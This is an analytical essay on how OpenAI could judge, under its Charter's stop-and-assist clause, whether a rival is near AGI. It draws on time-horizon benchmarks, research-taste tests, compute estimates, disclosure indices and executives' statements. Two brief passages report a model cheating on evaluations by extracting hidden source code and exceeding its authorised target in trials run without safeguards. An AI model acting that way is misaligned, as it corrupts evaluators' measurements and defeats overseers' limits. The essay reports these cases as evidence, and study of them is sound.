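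The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

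Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated for the model depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

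The biggest doubt is whether the time horizon applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, those gaps equal 20 or 21 months of progress, which is most of the trigger's two-year window. Naam also thinks real-world horizons are growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because his benchmark figures are partly extrapolations, but a judge who treated the time horizon as a measure of ability on the job could easily be wrong by more than a year.

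This may be partly because developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

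### Tests of AI on AI research

If AI does much of the research at a rival, a project that looks slow could suddenly speed up. Besides writing code, that research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers often call taste.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a benchmark to measure one part of it. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so the tested model's coding ability doesn't affect its score. There are eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. They also hired 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments.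 The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

The main result is a ratio that they call the compute multiplier:

chip hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach it.

If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. With six attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human.

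From 2023 until December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Over the two years in the trigger, doubling every 5 months would multiply it by about 28, and doubling every 1.7 months would multiply it by about 18,000. Even if the trend continued, that range would be too wide to help a judge much.

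Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of models' final results, regardless of how much computing the models used. That measure has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching results an expert could reach, but the quality of their best results has improved more slowly.

The tasks are easier to mark than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts, who always had the scoring rule, might also have done worse without it. None of the models' 540 submissions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

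TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it can't show whether a model would choose a good one. The evidence on that question is less favourable to AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and they estimated human agreement at 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that human communities later did, and found that the AI fell well short. Both studies count agreement with people as success, so a model with better ideas than its judges would score badly. But nothing in the results suggests that this happened.

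Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, about two years from now. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on a single chip. The forecast also covers the whole field, so a judge would still have to work out how the chance divides among particular companies.

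### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 a post on the blog mlumiste.com argued that OpenAI had already met the condition in its own Charter. The post claimed that Sam Altman's published timelines for AGI averaged about two years, that OpenAI's best model trailed models from Anthropic and Google on the Arena ranking, and that Anthropic and Google are safety-conscious. It concluded that OpenAI should stop competing and help one of them.

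The claim about timelines is stronger for relying on statements by OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman. But an average forecast of two years does not imply a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives in six months and a 60% chance that it takes three years, the average is two years, but the chance of AGI within two years is only 40%. The average may also combine statements that Altman made at different times and with different meanings of AGI.

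The most important gap in the argument is the step from AGI being near to a particular rival being near. If there is a 60% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, Anthropic meets the trigger only if it would be among the successful developers in more than 83% of those cases. The judge also cannot combine the rivals' chances. If Anthropic and Google each had a 45% chance, and there were a 60% chance that at least one succeeded, neither company would be more likely than not to succeed.

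A reasonable way to repair this step is to note that first place on the Artificial Analysis index passed between the leading companies within weeks. This suggests that if one of them built AGI, the others might follow fairly soon, so Anthropic's chance would be close to the chance that anyone succeeds. The argument works only if the rival just has to come close to AGI while OpenAI is still short of it. If the rival has to be the likely winner, three evenly matched leaders would have about a 20% chance each. The argument also assumes that the leader doesn't pull away by using its AI to speed up its own research.

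The Arena ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, because it records which released model's answers people preferred in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's position soon changed. By the autumn Astra led Epoch's index, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of Google's newest model on the Artificial Analysis index. If OpenAI had stopped in March because of the ranking, it would have made a nearly irreversible decision based on a rival's lead that didn't last the year. On the looser reading of "before we do", OpenAI didn't need to be behind for the clause to apply, so the argument doesn't need the Arena ranking.

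The claim about safety needs different evidence. Testers can find out how a released model behaves. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials of a new test when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An outsider could run a similar test on a rival's model. But a well-behaved model doesn't show that its maker would delay a profitable release, and the clause also requires the rival to be "value-aligned".

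The March argument showed that OpenAI's public statements, taken at face value, come close enough to the condition that the company ought to explain why it doesn't apply, though it didn't establish that the trigger had been met. The case for an explanation has probably become stronger since March, mainly because AI has become much better at research and hardly at all because of who leads a ranking.

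### Models that outsiders cannot test

This evidence covers only released models, and developers finish a model some time before they release it. For example, by late September 2026 Google had released nothing above its cheaper Flash range for more than seven months. On 30 September it offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected users, and Argon scored 53 on the index, against 30 for Google's previous top model and 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A judge relying on the index the day before would have put Google 12 points behind OpenAI. But Google already had a model level with OpenAI's best, and had presumably had something close to it for weeks or months.

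The delay was shorter for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) tested a version before release and recorded its observations on 23 September, but did not publish them until 9 November, 47 days later. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so it was producing research results before customers could use it.

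Estimates of the usual gap between internal and released models are rough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a graph that places some of Anthropic's internal models alongside its public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, estimated from the graph that two of the internal versions differed from their public counterparts by about three weeks of progress. This is one reader's inference, and it compares versions of what seem to be the same models. It excludes any newer model that Anthropic had not yet released, so the full gap could be much longer.

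The delay in these cases ranges from a few weeks to several months, and how much it matters depends on the speed of progress. If the multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured kept doubling every three months, an internal model seven weeks ahead of the released one would be about 1.4 times as efficient at research, and one seven months ahead would be five times as efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, so a delay of the same length now covers roughly twice as much progress.

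OpenAI's staff know their own internal models but see only what rivals release. If they compare the two, they will tend to overestimate OpenAI's lead and be slower to conclude that a rival is close to AGI.

### What a judge can infer from a release

A released model mostly shows the minimum that a rival can do. If the model completes a task without cheating, the rival has that ability and may have a better unreleased model. Giving the model more time to think can also reveal abilities that a shorter test missed. The judge has to rule out cheating and check that the answers weren't in the model's training data, but both checks are feasible.

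A judge who treats benchmark scores as a measure of useful work may overestimate a rival, because models do best on tasks that a computer can mark, and much paid work isn't like that. The judge may also underestimate a rival that hasn't released its best model. The judge has no reason to expect these errors to cancel out and should estimate each separately.

A high ranking is also only weak evidence that a company is close to AGI, because strong companies often rank highly whether or not they are close. Suppose a rival that will build AGI within two years has an 80% chance of having a model in the top three, and a rival that won't has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so a judge who initially put the chance of AGI within two years at 25% would raise it only to 31%. On the same figures, the judge would lower it to 14% for a rival with no model in the top three. Google would have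 looked like such a rival for much of 2026.

A model that did well across a broad sample of real jobs would be much stronger evidence, since few projects far from AGI could produce one. If independent testers found that a rival's released model outperformed workers in most occupations, they would have shown that the rival had built AGI as the Charter defines it. But the two years in which OpenAI was supposed to help would already have passed.

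## What published papers and estimates of computing power show

Tests of released models measure work that a rival finished weeks or months ago. The trigger concerns the next two years, so a judge also needs to know what the rival is putting into its next models. Outsiders can see some of its methods, because researchers publish them, and some of its computing power, because large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and money that are hard to hide.

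### What a reader can learn from papers

A run of papers on one subject shows what a developer's researchers were working on, at least until recently. If a rival publishes several papers on training AI to finish week-long projects, it is probably trying to build systems that need little supervision. A rival that stops publishing on a subject is harder to interpret, because it may have given up or found something valuable.

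Papers can also show how models improve as they grow. Researchers often train a series of small models with increasing amounts of computing power and measure each one's log-perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts the next piece of unseen text. If the results fall on a smooth curve, the researchers, or a reader who has the curve, can extend it to predict the log-perplexity of a much larger model before it is trained. But log-perplexity doesn't measure how well a model does a job, so the reader would still have to guess what work the larger model could do.

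Some papers report gains in efficiency. If a rival publishes a training method that reaches the same log-perplexity with a third of the computing power, the effect for that training is the same as tripling its chips, but without a purchase that an outsider could notice. Whoever judges whether the rival is close to AGI would need to know whether the gain holds for the largest models and whether the rival actually uses the method. A paper about small models may not show either.

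A rival is least likely to publish its most valuable methods, so its papers will mostly describe work it loses little by sharing. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using confidential details to move faster. That is a reasonable aim, but OpenAI is one of those developers, so a judge there is among the readers Anthropic most wants to keep from seeing the evidence.

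When secrecy is normal, a rival's silence is also weak evidence that it is close to AGI. Suppose a rival that will build AGI within two years has a 95% chance of publishing nothing revealing, and a rival that won't has an 85% chance. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise a 25% estimate of AGI within two years to only 27%.

### How much developers still publish

In its Charter, OpenAI says that it publishes most of its AI research but expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. So when OpenAI promised to act if a rival came close to AGI, it already expected the progress of at least one leading developer to become harder to judge from publications. OpenAI did not mention the commercial reasons for secrecy, which have grown a great deal since 2018.

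The most systematic measurements come from a yearly index run by researchers at Stanford and other institutions. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they scored 13 companies on indicators that each cover something a company might disclose, and gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices. The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University (2025) called a significant decline from the year before. The researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies, which may explain some of the decline.

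Rankings within one year avoid part of that problem. Six companies have appeared in every edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* since 2023. Among those six, OpenAI fell from second place to sixth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among six companies that scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models.

The index covers much that has no bearing on AGI, such as copyright, and a company could score well while keeping its best methods secret. But a few of the gaps in disclosure matter here. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. That information includes energy use, which would help outsiders estimate how much computing a model needed.

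Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values inside a model). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that leading developers have stopped disclosing parameter counts, though outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training.

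Publication counts are weak evidence of how close a lab is to AGI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog for 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's for 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. DeepMind published far more per year than the others, but the count compares papers with blog posts and treats minor results like major ones. For the same reasons, OpenAI's shorter list doesn't suggest that it was the furthest from AGI.

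In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more openly because leading AI companies were releasing less of their research.

Job advertisements reveal some of what companies no longer publish in papers, because a company has to describe the people it wants to hire. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used these descriptions to look for future products and expected bottlenecks. They found a fast increase in sales and other customer-facing roles. A judge might take this as a sign that a rival is putting more of its effort into selling its existing models, but a company can hire salespeople and pursue AGI at the same time. Advertisements also show only whom a company wants to hire, and its best researchers may have joined without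 answering one.

### System cards, risk reports and share filings

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. A developer can run tests that outsiders can't, including tests on its own research problems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do research autonomously. But a system card normally comes out with the model, so as evidence it has the same main weakness as released models. The developer also chooses the tests and interprets the results.

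The same productivity figure can support very different conclusions about AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain observed among its staff, or a gain of about 40 times. The post's guess is that speeding up researchers' work about 5 times would be enough, and its interpretation of another forecasting model gives about 8 times. A judge who accepted Anthropic's productivity figure would still have to choose among these estimates to decide whether it is alarming.

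New laws have led AI developers to publish more safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

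The missing thresholds make it harder to judge whether a rival is close to AGI. If a rival had committed in advance to a measurable level at which AI could automate its research, and then announced that a model had reached it, that would be strong evidence that the rival was close. Without such a level, the company can decide afterwards what its results mean. The frameworks are more useful for judging whether a rival is "safety-conscious", since they at least record promises that outsiders can compare with later conduct.

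Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue that their models' dangers are acceptably low. These reports are relevant to how close a developer is to AGI when they argue that AI is not yet speeding up research very much. Readers can't check that argument without the underlying data, and METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that measuring AI's effect on the pace of research requires direct evidence from inside companies.

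A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The judge can learn Anthropic's intentions from this, but not its progress. The prospectus is more informative about Anthropic's finances, which offer one way to estimate its computing power.

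### How outsiders estimate computing power

Outsiders can begin with chip sales, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and most of them report their revenue. Epoch AI uses financial reports and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each has sold. It adds up different models by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many of a certain kind of simple calculation per second counts as 2.3 H100s. The world's total exceeded 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

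The next step, working out who uses the chips, is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains its method for each developer. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of its computers, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The calculation starts from that figure.

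1. Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI thinks it is probably the computers alone. It allows a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the computers draw less.
2. Work out which chips use the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to six months for installation.
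3. Divide the power among those chips, using the known consumption of a server, and convert the result into H100 equivalents.

Each step involves uncertain numbers, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing a new plausible value for each number every time. It reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. For OpenAI, the median is 1.74 million H100 equivalents and the range is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

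As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. This gave 1.64 million, very close to the power method's result, although the two methods use mostly different data. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gave a figure about a third higher than the power method.

Anthropic had disclosed no comparable figure for its electrical capacity. Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger than its competitor, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Amazon chips make up a large share of Anthropic's supply and do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. The best public figure for Anthropic's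 capacity is awkward to rely on because it comes from OpenAI, which would also be judging Anthropic, one of its main rivals, under the clause.

Satellite photographs of data centres provide a partial check on estimates of computing power. They can show how large the buildings are, whether a substation is finished and how much cooling equipment stands outside. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment puts a rough limit on how many chips can run. This check works best when one developer has a whole site to itself, as Anthropic seems to have at Amazon's campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Amazon chips at the end of 2025, which would draw about 610 megawatts at roughly 870 watts each. Those chips are equivalent to 470,000 H100s, or about 40% of the total estimated for Anthropic, which makes a total of more than a million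 H100 equivalents believable.

The spending figures fit less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its electrical capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year or paid less for its chips, or that the two figures may count different things.

Google presents almost the opposite problem. Outsiders have a fair idea of how many chips it owns, about 5 million H100 equivalents, but not how many its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the chips were installed and running, and that DeepMind's work took up 46% of those:

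4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million.

The 46% figure could plausibly be as low as 32% or as high as 67%. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, but the cloud half includes some of DeepMind's models, and the other half includes advertising and search.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results for five developers.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range |
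|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, whose Colossus data centres are well known to outside analysts. OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in the uncertain numbers. Even so, the top of the range is less than three times the bottom for most of the five, and a judge is unlikely to know anything else about a rival's internal work that precisely.

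### Changes since December 2025

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, but they describe December 2025, and the companies have grown quickly since then. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If both figures are right, Anthropic's spending has risen from 42% of OpenAI's to about 80% in a year. A judge who relied on the December estimates would miss most of this change.

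However, spending can grow faster than the number of chips if prices rise. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic reported an operating loss for the quarter and blamed it mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts. Anthropic said this computing power "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply. If the average price had risen by half, four times the spending would buy only 2.7 times as many chips.

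Dollar commitments for later years are even harder to convert into capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its total from the first version of the prospectus. A week later, Nolan reported about $895 billion of commitments from the amended version, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. To judge the trigger's two-year window, someone would need to know how much capacity arrives by the end of 2028, which a dollar total doesn't show.

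A rival's computing power can also grow faster than the world's supply of chips, because the rival can rent chips from other companies. The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6 million H100 equivalents, or some 40% of the world total in January 2026. Forlini reports that Anthropic made several deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. An outsider's projection in April, based on Anthropic's existing suppliers, would have left out these deals.

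Those suppliers are better informed than the public. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing power, which could inform their own strategies. Google, which is also a rival of Anthropic and an investor in it, therefore probably knows more about Anthropic's capacity than OpenAI does.

### How developers divide their computing power

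Chips can't train the next model while they are serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research, including training. For Anthropic, Epoch AI infers from press reports that $4.1 billion went to research and $2.7 billion to serving customers, so research took about 60%.

OpenAI had 46% more total computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If each company divided its chips between research and other uses as it divided its spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and Anthropic about 720,000, a lead of 21%. A judge interested in future models should prefer the research comparison, although it rests on weaker data.

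Developers can move chips from serving customers to research without building anything. If OpenAI had moved half of its customer-serving chips, its research capacity would have risen by 50%. Customers might have noticed slower service or tighter limits, but they would probably have blamed high demand. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing also went on experiments rather than on training the final versions of models, so an outsider who estimated the size of its largest training run would have missed most of that computing.

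Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee its actions, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of its research computing and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week's figures can't show a trend, but if Anthropic repeated the estimate every quarter, a rise in the 12% would be one of the more useful public signs that AI was taking over its research. The 6% is relevant to whether Anthropic is "safety-conscious", but a judge would need comparable figures from other developers to know if it is high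 or low.

### Why computing power does not give a date

To estimate a date for AGI from computing power, a judge needs to know how much computing power AGI requires and how quickly better methods are reducing that amount. Nobody knows how much AGI requires, and the developers keep private much of the evidence on how quickly better methods are reducing it.

Suppose that, with today's methods, AGI would take 100 times as much computing as a rival's largest training run so far. Suppose also that the rival can triple the size of its largest run each year, which is about how fast OpenAI's electrical capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. If better methods make each unit of computing *e* times as productive every year, the rival's effective computing power grows by a factor of 3*e* a year. It reaches the requirement after *t* years, where

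(3*e*)^*t* = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log 3*e*.

The table gives the answer for three invented rates of efficiency gain and three invented guesses about the requirement. The rival has the same chips in every case.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | AGI needs 10 times the largest run | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
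| 6 times | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |

In the middle column, the rival reaches AGI more than a year after the two-year window closes if efficiency improves slowly, and almost five months before it closes if efficiency improves fast. A judge who thought all nine cases equally likely would give the rival a 44% chance of success within two years, because four of the nine fall inside the window. If the judge dropped the highest requirement as too pessimistic, the chance would rise to 67%, and OpenAI would have to stop competing. The calculation also assumes that AGI arrives as soon as there is enough computing power.

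Better chip counts would hardly improve the estimated date. Outsiders have already measured chips more carefully than the other inputs, and chips affect the date least. The top of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is about twice the bottom. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in the middle row, a twofold error moves the date by about four months. The choice between slow and fast efficiency gains moves it by eighteen months, and the choice between the lowest and highest requirements by more than two years.

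Since efficiency comes from research, a judge might try to predict it from the rival's staff and chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. In this model, a developer that quadruples its research computing makes progress 1.87 times as fast with no extra labour. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in research computing, which Anthropic had good reason to expand as its researchers became more productive. If he is right, outsiders can anticipate more of a rival's speed than METR's figure suggests, because they can roughly track chips and have no way to watch AI doing research.

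A judge should be careful about dismissing a rival for having few chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading Chinese laboratories compete globally with fewer resources, but its estimates so far cover only American developers. When computing power grows ninefold a year, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power, equally good methods and the same rate of improvement would be only about a year behind. If the leader were less than a year from AGI, that project would also be within the two-year window.

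## What company leaders say

The leaders of AI companies know much of what outsiders have to estimate, such as how well their unreleased models work and what their chips are training. They also often talk about AGI in public interviews. But it is hard for a judge to tell what they mean by "AGI" and whether they would say the same thing if it were ten years away.

### Sam Altman's statements since 2023

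Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 that AGI could come soon or far in the future. By December 2024, he expected OpenAI to reach it "sooner than most people in the world think" but thought it would "matter much less", Alex Heath reported for The Verge. Altman expected many of the dangers to come later, during a long period between AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If he is right, OpenAI tied its stop-and-assist promise to a milestone that matters less than it seemed to in 2018.

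In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". That month, according to Fortune (2025), he told fans to lower their expectations after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly made a breakthrough. OpenAI has a scale of five levels of progress towards AGI, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI".

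In September 2025, Sam Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if no model could do things beyond human ability by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). In a December interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central also quotes him as complaining that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's Charter had contained a definition of AGI for seven years.

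Sam Altman's best-known statement on AGI, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it", appeared in a *Forbes* profile by Richard Nieva in February 2026. People often leave out "or very close to it" when they quote him. A few days later he called the remark "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman*. He conceded that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* notes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought that AGI was still quite far away and that neither he nor Altman should declare it, according to iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*.

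Altman's later statements are also hard to reconcile. On a podcast in July, he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control.) In an August interview for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), he said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that he would call AGI. On a podcast released on 6 December, a little over four months after the July one and after AI had improved quickly, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

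At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can come close to it "before we do", and OpenAI could argue that its promise has lapsed. A judge should ask for evidence that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Tech Trenches, a software newsletter, points out that OpenAI's launch materials contained no result for GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations.

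### Leaders of rival companies

Since the clause concerns rivals, their leaders' statements should matter more to a judge than Altman's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

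Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. In January 2026 he put the chance of building one by the end of the decade at about 50%.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years. In July 2026 he posted "We are in the Singularity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight", without saying when it would arrive.

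### Comparing the statements with the trigger

The table compares some of the leaders' statements with what the trigger requires.

| Statement | Charter's definition? | Whose AI? | Probability given? | Has it come due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Possibly | OpenAI's | No | It has no date |
| Altman, August 2026: an internal AGI by the end of the year | Unclear; a system he "would call AGI" | OpenAI's | No | Due on 31 December |
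| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | No | Anyone's | No | Due about now |
| Hassabis, January 2026: AGI by the end of the decade | No | Anyone's | About 50% | Not yet |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | No | Anyone's | "Probably" | Yes, and it looks wrong |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025: superintelligence in sight | No | Anyone's | No | It has no date |

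None of these statements is enough to meet the trigger. Hassabis comes closest to giving a usable number, but his 50% covers four or five years. If the chance is the same each year, that implies only a 24% to 29% chance in the first two years for the whole field. The March 2026 argument that OpenAI should already have stopped had a similar problem, because it relied on an average of Altman's timelines.

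Anthropic's forecast is harder to judge. AI has helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics, which fits part of Amodei's description. But METR doubts that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the model may not yet match the best people across most fields.

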